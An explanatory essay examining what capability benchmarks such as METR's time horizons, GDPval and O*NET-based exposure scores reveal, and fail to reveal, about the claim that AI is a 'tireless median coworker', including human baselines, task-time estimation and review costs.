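# What capability benchmarks miss when AI is described as a tireless median coworker

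## What it means to call AI a tireless median coworker

People who build, sell and forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often describe it as an employee. In a common version, it is a "median" worker, near the middle of its field, who never gets tired and whom any company could hire to work at a computer. The comparison started as a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of the thinking work people do. Forecasters now also use the comparison to reason about jobs and pay, and software firms use it to sell products.

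Much of the published evidence about what AI can do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. A high score is good evidence that an AI can solve problems of that kind, but weaker evidence of how it would do as a coworker, because a job includes a good deal that no benchmark contains. How much weaker depends on what people mean when they call AI a tireless median coworker, and they have meant different things.

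### Where the phrase comes from

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the phrase in an interview with the investor Reid Hoffman. According to the summary in Video Highlight's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he equated AGI with a median human whom you could hire as a co-worker, able to do anything you would be happy to have a remote co-worker do. Hoffman's *AI for the Next Era* places the interview at a one-day summit that he hosted with a fellow partner at the venture-capital firm Greylock. Chartable's *OpenAI's Sam Altman AI for the Next Era* dates the summit to August 2022, and the video came out that September.

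According to a second summary of the video, under the title Greylock's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2022), Altman considered the "meta-skill" of learning to figure things out essential, and reserved the word "superintelligence" for a system smarter than all of humanity combined. His median human was therefore a hypothetical recruit who could train for nearly any desk profession. He was defining a future system rather than describing the models of 2022.

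The phrase reached a wider public a year later, though some of the coverage got its source wrong. New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023), a profile from 25 September, quoted Altman equating AGI with "a median human that you could hire as a co-worker". The line appeared in a passage about his being tone-deaf, as an example of how he habitually talks rather than as something he had told the magazine's reporter. Three days later a notice from the Oxford Internet Institute, *Tech bros like OpenAI's Sam Altman keep obsessing* (2023), misattributed the profile to the New Yorker. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire* made the same mistake and repeated a claim that Altman had used the term in 2022 on Lex Fridman's podcast. That claim also looks wrong, because New York Magazine mentions an appearance on Fridman's podcast in March 2023, and the "remote coworker"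 wording that IBTimes UK quotes closely matches summaries of the Hoffman interview. The Greylock summit is the most likely origin of the phrase.

Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, called the comparison "a bit offensive", IBTimes UK reported. Matching a median coworker is also a lower standard than OpenAI's formal definition of AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) quotes the company's 2018 wording, under which AGI must "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

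Neither definition mentions stamina. The technology writer Daniel Miessler added it early, in *OpenAI's Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means* (2023), where he wrote that Altman's trainable coworker would work consistently "without getting tired" and that a company could hire a thousand of them, or a million. The employment test is older than either man's version. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects rival definitions, including an earlier one under which human-level AI would imply the automation of most tasks that people do for pay.

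### Tasks, projects, jobs and agents

For a bookkeeper at a small building firm, matching one month's bank statement to the invoices is a task, meaning a bounded piece of work with a clear instruction and a result that somebody can check. Closing the books for the quarter is a project. It takes dozens of tasks that nobody can fully list at the start, and their results have to fit together. The job is everything the firm pays the bookkeeper to do, including taking phone calls from suppliers, noticing that a subcontractor may have billed twice, and answering for the figures when the tax office writes.

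Suppose a researcher collects 100 bank statements with their invoices and works out the correct match for each. That collection is a benchmark. An AI that gets 80 of them right has a success rate of 80%.

To attempt such a task, the AI usually has to act as an agent, which is a model that works on a task over many steps with tools. It might open the spreadsheet, try a match, find that the totals disagree and look for the missing invoice. The scaffold is the software around the model that passes in the files, runs the formulas the model writes, returns the results, and perhaps stops the run after 200 steps. If the researcher adds a way to search the firm's old emails, the same model may get 90 statements right instead of 80. A success rate therefore depends on the model, the scaffold and the set of tasks, and the researcher's 80% doesn't show whether the agent could close the quarter.

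### The remote worker and the research intern

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay of forecasts called *Situational Awareness*. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), highlighted his prediction that by 2027 chatbots would be replaced by something "more like an agent, like a coworker". He called this a "drop-in remote worker", a system that an employer would bring into a job much as it brings in a new remote employee. To fill that role, he thought, the chatbots of the time needed enough memory to take in the background to a job, more computation for thinking before they answer, and full use of a computer.

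In the extract of his essay reproduced on the web page *Dynamic Layout*, he anticipates models "as smart as PhDs or experts" working beside people as coworkers. Like Altman, he pictured AI as a coworker, but one more capable than the median worker.

OpenAI's "automated research intern" is a more modest idea. Altman set it as a target on a livestream in October 2025 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*), and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September 2026 that the company had met it. The post defines an intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person a few days. People at the company still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

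Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) focused on the qualifiers (well-defined tasks, a human steering, days rather than months) and on the fact that OpenAI wrote the definition, took the measurements and judged the results itself. That complaint is fair, though the definition is at least explicit. Unusually for an intern, the system it describes can do work that takes an experienced researcher several days, but it isn't in charge of anything. OpenAI says its system can now do tasks of this kind, and its next target, for March 2028, is an AI researcher, which Harvey describes as an AI that handles entire research projects.

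Altman has also changed his own wording. In late 2025, in a remark quoted in TeamDay's *Sam Altman*, he described GPT-5.2 Pro as a coworker to whom you can assign an hour's worth of tasks and "get something you like better back" 70 or 74% of the time. The number comes from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work products, on which the model beat or tied human experts in 74.1% of cases, so "like better" counts ties as wins. The larger change is in the comparison, which went from a median human doing anything a remote colleague might do in 2022 to an expert doing an hour of work in 2025. The newer claim sets a higher standard of skill but covers less work, so it can be true without the older one having come true.

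### Headcount, wages and the case for the description

Forecasters like the coworker comparison because, unlike a test score, it fits into an economic model. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) treats the arrival of AI that matches people on all cognitive tasks as the crucial question, since machines could then replace human labour on a wide scale. A forecaster who assumes that one running copy of an AI does the work of one median employee can convert the number of copies that the world's data centres can run into a number of extra workers, and the cost of running a copy into a wage. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, makes the second conversion in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He expects the price of agents' services to fall to the cost of the computing because the supply of agents is close to unlimited. A person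 who sells the same service could then hardly charge more.

The comparison depends on how much human work an agent's workday equals. OpenAI calculated that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a day. At that ratio, a forecaster who treated each agent-workday as a human workday would conclude that a laboratory of 1,000 researchers had grown to the equivalent of 4,100. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* warns against this reading because the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents can replace. An agent that spends eight hours on an approach that fails still adds a full workday to the count.

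The best defence of the description is that on many desk tasks AI is already faster than a person, costs less for each piece of work, and is available at any hour. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where they helped researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding the sessions, as one would expect if an agent now gives a good enough answer immediately. Some researchers also run four or more agents at once, which a single colleague could not match, so in this respect the comparison understates what AI can do. An employer might reasonably accept somewhat worse work in exchange for these advantages.

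AI is not necessarily cheaper than an employee. OpenAI's median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day in August, at the prices the company charges customers. Over 230 working days, that comes to about $138,000, which is comparable to a salary. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the highest spending at $23,000 a day. The money may buy far more work than a salary would, which would lower the cost of each finished piece, but an employer has to know how many pieces are usable before claiming a saving.

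AI agents can work around the clock, but their output may still have to wait for human review. An advertisement from Athena, which sells AI agents to large companies, shows a duty roster with humans working from 09:00 to 18:00 and agents working 24 hours a day. The agent files a draft at 02:30 and delivers an analysis at 07:02, but the work waits until 09:15, when a human controller reviews it and makes one edit.

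### Four claims to test

Calling AI a tireless median coworker combines four claims: that it performs as well as the median worker in some group, that it does so across a whole job, that the quality of its work holds up however long it works, and that employers can rely on it as they would on a colleague. Evidence for one claim does little to support the others.

"The middle" has no clear meaning until the group is specified. *Pathways to AGI* points out that the companies' definitions could refer to the best human at a task, a human picked at random, or an average over all humanity. For example, the median bookkeeper keeps a building firm's books every week, which the median adult cannot do. Miessler ran into the same problem with Altman's phrase, since the median IQ is 100 and he guessed that a solid programmer or lawyer needs one nearer 120. The LessWrong post *If your AGI definition excludes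 most humans it sucks* defends the ordinary person as the standard, and a commenter there sensibly proposes using the median human with appropriate training instead.

Testing an AI on individual tasks doesn't show whether it can do a whole job, so the whole job needs its own test. A pocket calculator adds better than almost every bookkeeper, never tires and hardly ever makes a mistake, but it doesn't replace the bookkeeper. If an AI does nine of a job's ten duties superbly, somebody still has to do the tenth, so the firm saves hours but may still need to keep the post. Second Thoughts' *I'm a Senior Software Engineer* prefers to judge AI by whether it displaces people at work, since anyone can see whether a person is still doing the job.

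"Tireless" can mean that an agent needs no sleep and does not get bored, which is true, or that its fortieth hour of work is as good as its first, which is doubtful. The truth of the first meaning tends to make the second seem more credible. But over a long piece of work, mistakes have time to build on each other. If the agent enters a wrong opening balance in January, every later month can come out wrong even if the method is flawless. For a similar reason, *Clarifying and predicting AGI* includes duration in its definition of a "t-AGI", a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-second AGI wins at quick trivia, and a one-hour AGI wins at problem sets and short articles. Time horizons, which state the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate, rest on a similar idea.

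Relying on a colleague partly means not having to watch them work. In OpenAI's records for the six months before its September post, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Those tasks count as successes, but they might have failed if the agent had been left alone. Udinmwen reports a later figure for unaided work at OpenAI, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A manager who cannot predict which half will fail has to check all of the work.

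A coworker also relies on colleagues for help. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that many of the company's staff connect their ChatGPT to the office messaging system, and that people really dislike it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help with a task. They would happily do the same work if the coworker asked. OpenAI's staff are presumably as well disposed to AI as any workforce, so an agent at another company may have a harder time than the bookkeeper would getting a missing invoice from another department.

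## Choosing the human worker to compare with

In 2025 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had both employees and outside contractors attempt a handful of repairs that its own software needed. One program was stopping because it could not find a file. The employee who looked after the code fixed it in 5 minutes. A contractor, also a professional, took 81 minutes to produce an equally good fix, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025).

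An AI that took half an hour over this repair would take six times as long as the employee and less than half as long as the contractor. So the same AI could be worse than the median person who maintains that code but better than the median contractor, if this contractor is typical.

### Who the humans are

None of the best-known tests of AI at work compares it with the median worker. METR pays people, called baseliners, to attempt tasks so that it can measure how long the tasks take a human. Its baseliners are skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. GDPval uses experts from each occupation, the Remote Labor Index uses verified freelancers, and some research tests use the best of several recruited experts.

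Measuring how long a task takes requires people who can finish it. One of METR's tasks is to make a program for testing share-trading strategies run 30 times faster. Most office workers chosen at random couldn't do this, so there would be few completion times to measure.

Even a single time-horizon figure can be based on comparisons with several kinds of human worker. METR's original suite combined the first three sets of tasks below, and researchers have also calculated horizons from the other two.

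| Set of tasks | Human comparison | Where the human time comes from |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST (mostly software, 1 minute to 30 hours) | Outside professionals, with AI tools restricted | Timed attempts, successes only |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | The same pool of people, with AI tools allowed | Fixed at eight hours; the AI must match their average score |
| SWAA (single steps of under a minute) | METR's own staff | Timed answers, excluding general instructions |
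| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to public software) | An engineer with a few hours to learn the code | Annotators' estimates |
| WeirdML (machine-learning problems) | A median AI researcher without AI | A language model's estimates |

*WeirdML Time Horizons* does name a median, but it is the median of AI researchers, and nobody timed one.

Whether human baseliners may use AI tools matters more as the tools improve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that gives an AI model extra training. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models. People using the newer one, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. The pilot covered only one task, but it suggests that a human baseline time can go out of date quickly. An employer's alternative to an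 AI agent is now often an employee who uses AI, and the agent looks weaker next to that employee than next to a baseliner working without AI.

### How METR works out a human time

METR gives human baseliners the same instructions and tools as the agents, asks them to work as fast as they can, and records their screens and voices to prevent cheating. On HCAST, they earn bonuses for finishing and for finishing sooner than other baseliners. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times by multiplying all n times together and taking the nth root.

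Suppose three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, and a fourth gives up after six. Kwa and colleagues would count this as a two-hour task. They leave out the failed attempt and take the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4. An ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes. They prefer the geometric mean because it better predicts which tasks an AI will complete. One of the paper's main authors later wrote for METR that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

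A typical task has only about four human attempts (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*), so one unusually quick or slow person can change the result substantially. In a March note on its modelling, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. If only one person tried it, a two-hour task could therefore appear to take 40 minutes or six hours. With a spread that wide, the fastest of four people would typically need less than half the median time, so a test that uses the best of several experts is much harder to pass than one that uses a typical expert.

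Many tasks have no usable human time because nobody tried them or too few people succeeded. In METR's original paper, researchers estimated the time for 21 of the 169 tasks. In the larger suite of 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, 29% have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that long tasks are the most likely to have estimates. Those are the tasks that now separate the best models from one another.

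METR keeps adding long tasks. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks estimated to take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks with far longer estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Timing people on tasks this long is slow. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work, even if nobody gave up.

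Estimates of how long a task takes are rougher than measurements. METR's March note puts 80% of them within a factor of four of the true length, so a task rated at eight hours might take anywhere from two to 32. Kwa and colleagues also paid people to do four SWE-bench repairs that annotators had rated at under 15 minutes, and the repairs took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two repairs rated at one to four hours did take between two and three. The annotators had in mind an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code, but the people doing the repairs were new to it, so some of the short estimates may have been accurate for an engineer who knew the code.

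### Counting the people who failed

Kwa and colleagues gathered 558 human attempts at tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench, of which 286 succeeded. They give two reasons for leaving the failures out of the human times. Estimating how a person's chance of success grows with time would have taken many more attempts. Also, a substantial fraction of the failures seemed to have causes that don't apply to an AI, such as boredom, interruptions or too little expertise for the task. The pay scheme added to these failures, because a contractor facing a hard task could earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving on to an easier one.

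It makes sense to exclude human attempts that failed because of boredom, but less sense to exclude those that failed for lack of expertise, since an employer pays for failed work too. If half the people in a trade cannot do a task, timing only the other half makes the trade look more capable than it is.

Kwa and colleagues accept that leaving out failures makes human times too short, which makes AI look worse than it is. A horizon is measured in human time, so if the tasks an agent completes actually take people longer, the agent's horizon is longer too. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, could include these failures. It treats a failure after six hours as evidence that the task takes more than six hours. Even counting the fourth person in the example above as finishing at six hours would raise the estimated task time from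 2 hours to about 2.6.

ErnestScribbler (2026) made a correction of this kind in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis published on 29 November that also allowed for the small number of attempts on each task and for the tasks that have only estimates. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, so a ten-hour horizon would become roughly 13 to 15 hours. A systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a ten-hour horizon could be about 4 or 23 hours. The second result matters more for the coworker comparison because choosing slower or faster people as the standard has the same effect as such an error.

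These choices affect the rate of progress much less. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. If METR's baseliners are twice as fast as typical professionals on every task, every published horizon is half what it would be against typical professionals, but the ratio between this year's model and last year's stays the same. This reasoning fails if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger people, and ErnestScribbler could not test whether it did without more data from METR.

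Another correction would shorten horizons. When task times are noisy, the tasks with the longest listed times tend to be there partly because somebody overestimated them. METR's March note suggests that allowing for this would cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the cut could be anywhere from zero to 60%. The correction for failures is similar in size, so it is unclear whether applying both would make horizons longer or shorter than the published ones.

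The human workers' motivation can change the comparison even more. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* estimates the task length at which an AI's success rate drops below that of the humans. The figure in the title is about 845,000 years, but if people with better incentives did about twice as well as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes. When two success rates fall at nearly the same pace, a small change in either greatly shifts the point where they cross. The post's author agrees that METR needs better human baselines, but notes that assuming stronger humans delays the estimated date of human-level performance only from early to late 2026.

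### What an employee already knows

Much of the gap between 5 minutes and 81 comes from context, meaning what a worker knows about a project, employer and client before a task begins. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a programmer fixing a bug in software they maintain. The programmer can guess a likely cause from past bugs, knows where in the code to look, and understands the organisation's priorities well enough to decide whether a quick patch will do. None of this is in the bug report, and a skilled outsider would not know it.

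METR timed both an employee and a contractor on four of the repairs. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. In one case the employee took 20 minutes, while the contractor took 113 and produced a fix that still needed changes before METR could use it. Four repairs to one organisation's code are a very small sample, and the gap is presumably narrower for work that is similar at every employer.

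Kwa and colleagues also tried three AI models on the repairs. The models did about as well as one would predict from the contractors' times, and worse than one would predict from the employees' times. They dated from 2024 and are far weaker than today's models, so how they failed is now more interesting than their scores. Contractors got stuck on unfamiliar tools and asked questions such as "what is DVC?", whereas the models had trouble with the surrounding code rather than the tools. One repair meant writing simple comments in ten files. An employee did it in under five minutes, but no model completed it in about 30 runs.

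In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR now advises readers to think of a two-hour task as what a new hire or a freelance contractor could complete in two hours. If the gap on METR's own repairs applied elsewhere, an employee who knew the project would do the same work in 7 to 24 minutes. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

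Most of METR's tasks need little context by design, so the difference should be smaller there. Even so, METR thinks its human times are probably longer than an expert would need in everyday work. The baseliners' skill shortens those times. Kwa and colleagues believe their baseliners are much more skilled than the average software engineer, though engineers at the leading AI laboratories would be faster still. A baseliner is like an unusually able new employee on the first day of a job. Whether that person would be faster than the median employee with a year's experience there depends on how much of the job requires knowledge specific to that workplace.

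### Whether AI can learn the job

Newly hired junior software engineers often take weeks to contribute usefully, and Kwa and colleagues cite a human-resources magazine's estimate that onboarding can last from a few weeks to more than a year. Employers accept this because new employees improve. The bookkeeper at the building firm learns that one subcontractor tends to bill twice, that another always pays late but does pay, and that the owner wants to hear about any large invoice before it goes out. After six months, the bookkeeper is much more useful to the firm than an equally clever stranger.

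A benchmark of separate tasks can't measure how much a worker improves on the job. METR runs an agent on each task several times, but the runs are independent, so nothing the agent learns in one run helps it in the next. The human baseliners also start without experience of the particular task. The comparison is fair between newcomers, but it leaves out the months in which a human employee would pull ahead if the AI does not learn as well.

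One could reply that an AI doesn't have to learn as a person does. A model that can read a lot of text at once could go through the firm's accounts and correspondence at the start of every task. It can also keep notes on what it discovers, and software can search those notes and old records for anything relevant to the task. If one agent writes down that a subcontractor bills twice, every later copy can read the note, whereas some of what the bookkeeper knows is lost when the bookkeeper leaves the firm.

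Cotra takes the idea further in her March 2026 post, imagining manager AIs that divide a long project among worker AIs, all keeping records good enough that no single agent has to understand the whole. Because agents are cheap and patient, they could write far more documentation than a human team would tolerate. She doubts that this will fully work, because people on a project benefit from a sense of the bigger picture that their task lists don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs this sense might itself take two months of work. But she thinks the approach might succeed for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

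Some evidence supports her optimism. By the time she wrote, agents had produced a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run), each of which would take a person weeks or months. So agents can keep a long project going when the instructions are very precise. These projects are less informative about ordinary jobs, where much of the context is in people's heads.

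The November update included work that relies more on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its own researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. Newsroom America presents this as a weakness in judgement, which may be right. Missing context may also have played a part, since a METR researcher knows what the organisation has already tried and what it needs next. A talented new hire without that knowledge might also do poorly at this task in their first week.

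Neither result shows how much an agent improves at a particular job. To measure that, an employer would have to give an agent and a new hire the same job for three months, let the agent keep its notes, and compare the twelfth week's work with the first week's. METR's suite was not built for this. Its tasks are self-contained, and as of the METR post reviewing the method's limits, none involved a continuing exchange with a human. Notes and search should narrow the gap most in jobs that already leave a full written record. The bookkeeper's knowledge of the subcontractor is easy to write down, but the owner's idea of what counts as a large invoice may change from month to month without anyone recording it.

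### Questions to ask of a "human-level" claim

The meaning of a claim that an AI has reached human level depends on who the humans were, what their pay rewarded, how much they already knew about the work, and how the testers counted those who failed. OpenAI's description of its research intern, for instance, includes some tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. If that person already knows the project, the claim is a large one, since an outsider might need several weeks if the gap between insiders and outsiders were like the one METR found. If the person is a capable newcomer, someone on the team might do the same work in an afternoon. Pay matters because a salaried researcher has reason to persist with a task that a contractor working for bonuses would abandon. Failures matter too, because if one skilled person in three would never finish, the estimate of a few days applies only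 to those who would.

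## Dividing a job into tasks and scoring each one

Research on how much of a job AI can do usually starts with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of almost 1,000 occupations. O*NET replaced the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. For each occupation, it records the skills, knowledge and training people need, the conditions they work in, and the tasks they do.

O*NET describes each task in a single sentence. The building firm's bookkeeper falls under "bookkeeping, accounting, and auditing clerks", whose tasks include checking figures, reporting discrepancies in the records, banking cash and cheques, and general office duties such as filing and answering the telephone. Each task statement belongs to one occupation, but O*NET also has 41 broader work activities, such as processing information, that apply to every occupation. Researchers can use these to compare a bookkeeper with a nurse.

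O*NET's *Task Ratings* file contains survey ratings of tasks in 911 occupations on three scales. Relevance is the percentage of respondents who do the task, importance runs from 1 to 5, and frequency has seven steps, from once a year or less to hourly or more. Because the ratings are averages, they describe a composite bookkeeper. The bookkeeper at the building firm may spend every Thursday chasing subcontractors for paperwork, while a clerk in a hospital's accounts office never does this.

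### From task labels to an exposure score

An exposure score estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The best-known method comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors. For each O*NET task, they asked whether a language model would at least halve the time a person needs without lowering quality. In their middle estimate, a task counts fully if the model alone would do this, half if the model would need extra software built around it, and zero otherwise.

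The score also needs weights, since some tasks matter more than others. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe a way to calculate them from O*NET ratings. They divide each of a task's three ratings by the highest possible value and average the results. The task's weight is its average divided by the sum of the averages for all tasks in the occupation.

The table below combines these weights with Eloundou's labels for four of the bookkeeper's tasks. The tasks are real, but the ratings and labels are made up to keep the arithmetic short. A real calculation would use the occupation's full task list.

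| Task | Importance (of 5) | Relevance (of 100) | Frequency (of 7) | Average | Weight | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check figures and entries | 4.5 | 90 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 30% | 1 |
| Report discrepancies in records | 4.5 | 90 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 27% | ½ |
| Receive and bank cash and cheques | 4.0 | 70 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 23% | 0 |
| General office duties | 3.0 | 60 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 20% | ½ |

The four averages add up to 3.0, so checking figures gets a weight of 0.9 ÷ 3.0, or 30%. Multiplying each weight by its label and adding the results gives an exposure score of 53%.

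That figure depends heavily on how one counts tasks that need extra software, which may not exist yet. The bookkeeper's exposure is 77% if those tasks count fully and 30% if they don't count at all. Eloundou and her co-authors published all three versions. Their widely quoted result was that about 80% of US workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and about 19% had jobs in which at least half were. That forecast was about the models of early 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest.

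An exposure of 53% doesn't mean AI could save 53% of the bookkeeper's hours. O*NET's frequency scale measures how often people do a task rather than how long it takes, so a five-minute daily check can outweigh a report that takes two days every month. The label also doesn't distinguish a task that AI can take over from one that a person using AI can do twice as fast.

### What people use AI for

Since 2025, researchers have been able to compare these forecasts with records of use. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by the O*NET task they most resemble. The first edition, in February 2025, found that in about 36% of occupations AI was used for at least a quarter of tasks, and in about 4% it was used for at least three-quarters. By January 2026, Anthropic had pooled the data from all editions and put the first figure at 49%.

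Usage records are better evidence than a guess about what a model might do, because they show that somebody thought the AI was worth trying. But they don't show whether the result was good, or whether the person asking was a bookkeeper or a student with bookkeeping homework. The pooled figure also can't fall, since a task stays on the list once enough people have tried it. The safest conclusion is that people use AI for some of the work in many occupations and for nearly all of it in very few.

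*The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI economists Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, tests whether benchmark scores predict business customers' use of the company's most capable models. Departments tended to increase their use faster when models had improved more at their kind of work on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026).

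Squaring that correlation suggests that benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth between departments. With only 19 departments, a correlation this size could be due to chance. The OpenAI economists say that benchmarks miss some of what influences usage.

### GDPval

Exposure scores are judgements about tasks that an AI may never have been given, whereas GDPval gives the AI the work to do. Patwardhan and colleagues chose its occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US gross domestic product. From each sector, they took up to five mostly digital occupations, choosing those with the highest total pay. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if an AI model classed at least 60% of its O*NET tasks, by weight, as digital.

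Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. The occupations include lawyers, film editors, concierges, and accountants and auditors, but not bookkeeping clerks. Registered nurses also qualified as mostly digital, even though much of their work is physical. This may be partly because the weights don't measure hours.

Professionals from these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. They needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or other product that an expert made in response. Other professionals reviewed every task at least three times. The median task takes a professional four hours, and the longest takes 605.

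OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation. In one, reproduced on Patwardhan and colleagues' *GDPval* poster (2026), a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a manual for booking the houses where new members stay while they buy or build their own. The request comes with one document listing the steps and another containing the screenshots, and it describes what the finished PDF should look like and who will use it.

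To score the public tasks, experts in the same occupation compare the AI's product with the human expert's without being told which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. The blinding isn't perfect, because models have recognisable habits. Grok, for example, occasionally called itself Grok. Two experts judging the same product agreed 71% of the time on the paper's measure, so a fair amount of the score depends on taste.

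In the original 2025 results, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1. Graders judged its work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-4o, released the year before, had a win rate of 12.5%. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Thinking had reached 70.9% and GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74.1%, the score behind Altman's remark about an hour's worth of tasks. Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025) examined the 70.9% score alongside sample tasks. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported scores of 84.9% for GPT‑5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

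The human experts had long careers, and OpenAI accepted fewer than a tenth of the professionals who applied to write tasks. A model that matches or beats these experts five times out of six would probably beat the median worker in the same occupations even more often. When someone can fully describe a piece of desk work and provide everything needed for it in a folder, AI already outperforms the median worker in many of these occupations.

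Later scores are less useful for this purpose because they don't compare models with people. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July launch post for the next model, gives no win rate against experts. It reports scores on GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which judges compare models' work on the 220 public tasks with one another. The results are Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Artificial Analysis puts Claude Opus 5.5 first on the current version at 1866, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* fixes a reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Under the standard Elo formula, that gap means Opus 5.5 wins about 82% of the time against DeepSeek's model.

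Whether GDPval covers the right occupations depends on what one wants to know. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to build a general benchmark from shares of GDP or from O*NET. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields, such as chip design and cybersecurity. Their own benchmark, on which the best model scores 12%, deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. Their argument makes sense for an investor, but leaving out government and insurance would be odd for someone asking whether AI is like a median coworker, because many median coworkers are employed there.

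### Why "100 times faster and cheaper" is misleading

When OpenAI launched GDPval, it claimed that the best models could do the benchmark's tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. These figures include only the time the model spends running and the price of running it. They leave out the time and money spent checking the work and redoing it if it is bad.

Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out what happens when somebody does. A professional needed 404 minutes for an average public task, at a cost of $361. GPT-5 was 90 times faster, so it took about four and a half minutes, and its bill came to roughly 76 cents. But an expert then needed 109 minutes to review the result, which cost another $86. If the AI's work isn't good enough, the expert does the task from scratch. With M for the model's time, R for the review, H for the human's time and w for the model's win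 rate, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H = 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes.

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, so the expert has to redo the other 61% of tasks. Trying GPT-5 first saves an average of about 44 minutes out of 404, and the whole process is 1.12 times faster and 1.18 times cheaper than having the expert work without AI. GPT-4o was 327 times faster than the experts on its own, but trying it first made the work take longer.

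Better models increase the speedup considerably. If a model ran as quickly as GPT-5 and its work were acceptable 85% of the time, the process would be 2.3 times faster by the same formula. Even a model that never failed would make it at most 3.7 times faster, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking. To get close to 100 times faster, an employer would have to stop checking most of the work.

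The formula probably understates AI's usefulness in some ways. It leaves out that reviewers get faster with practice and can tell the model what to fix, and that managers also check human employees' work. But it also assumes that a failure does no harm beyond the time needed to redo the task. When experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 29% of its work on them as bad or worse, including roughly 3% as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Nearly half was usable but not as good as the human's.

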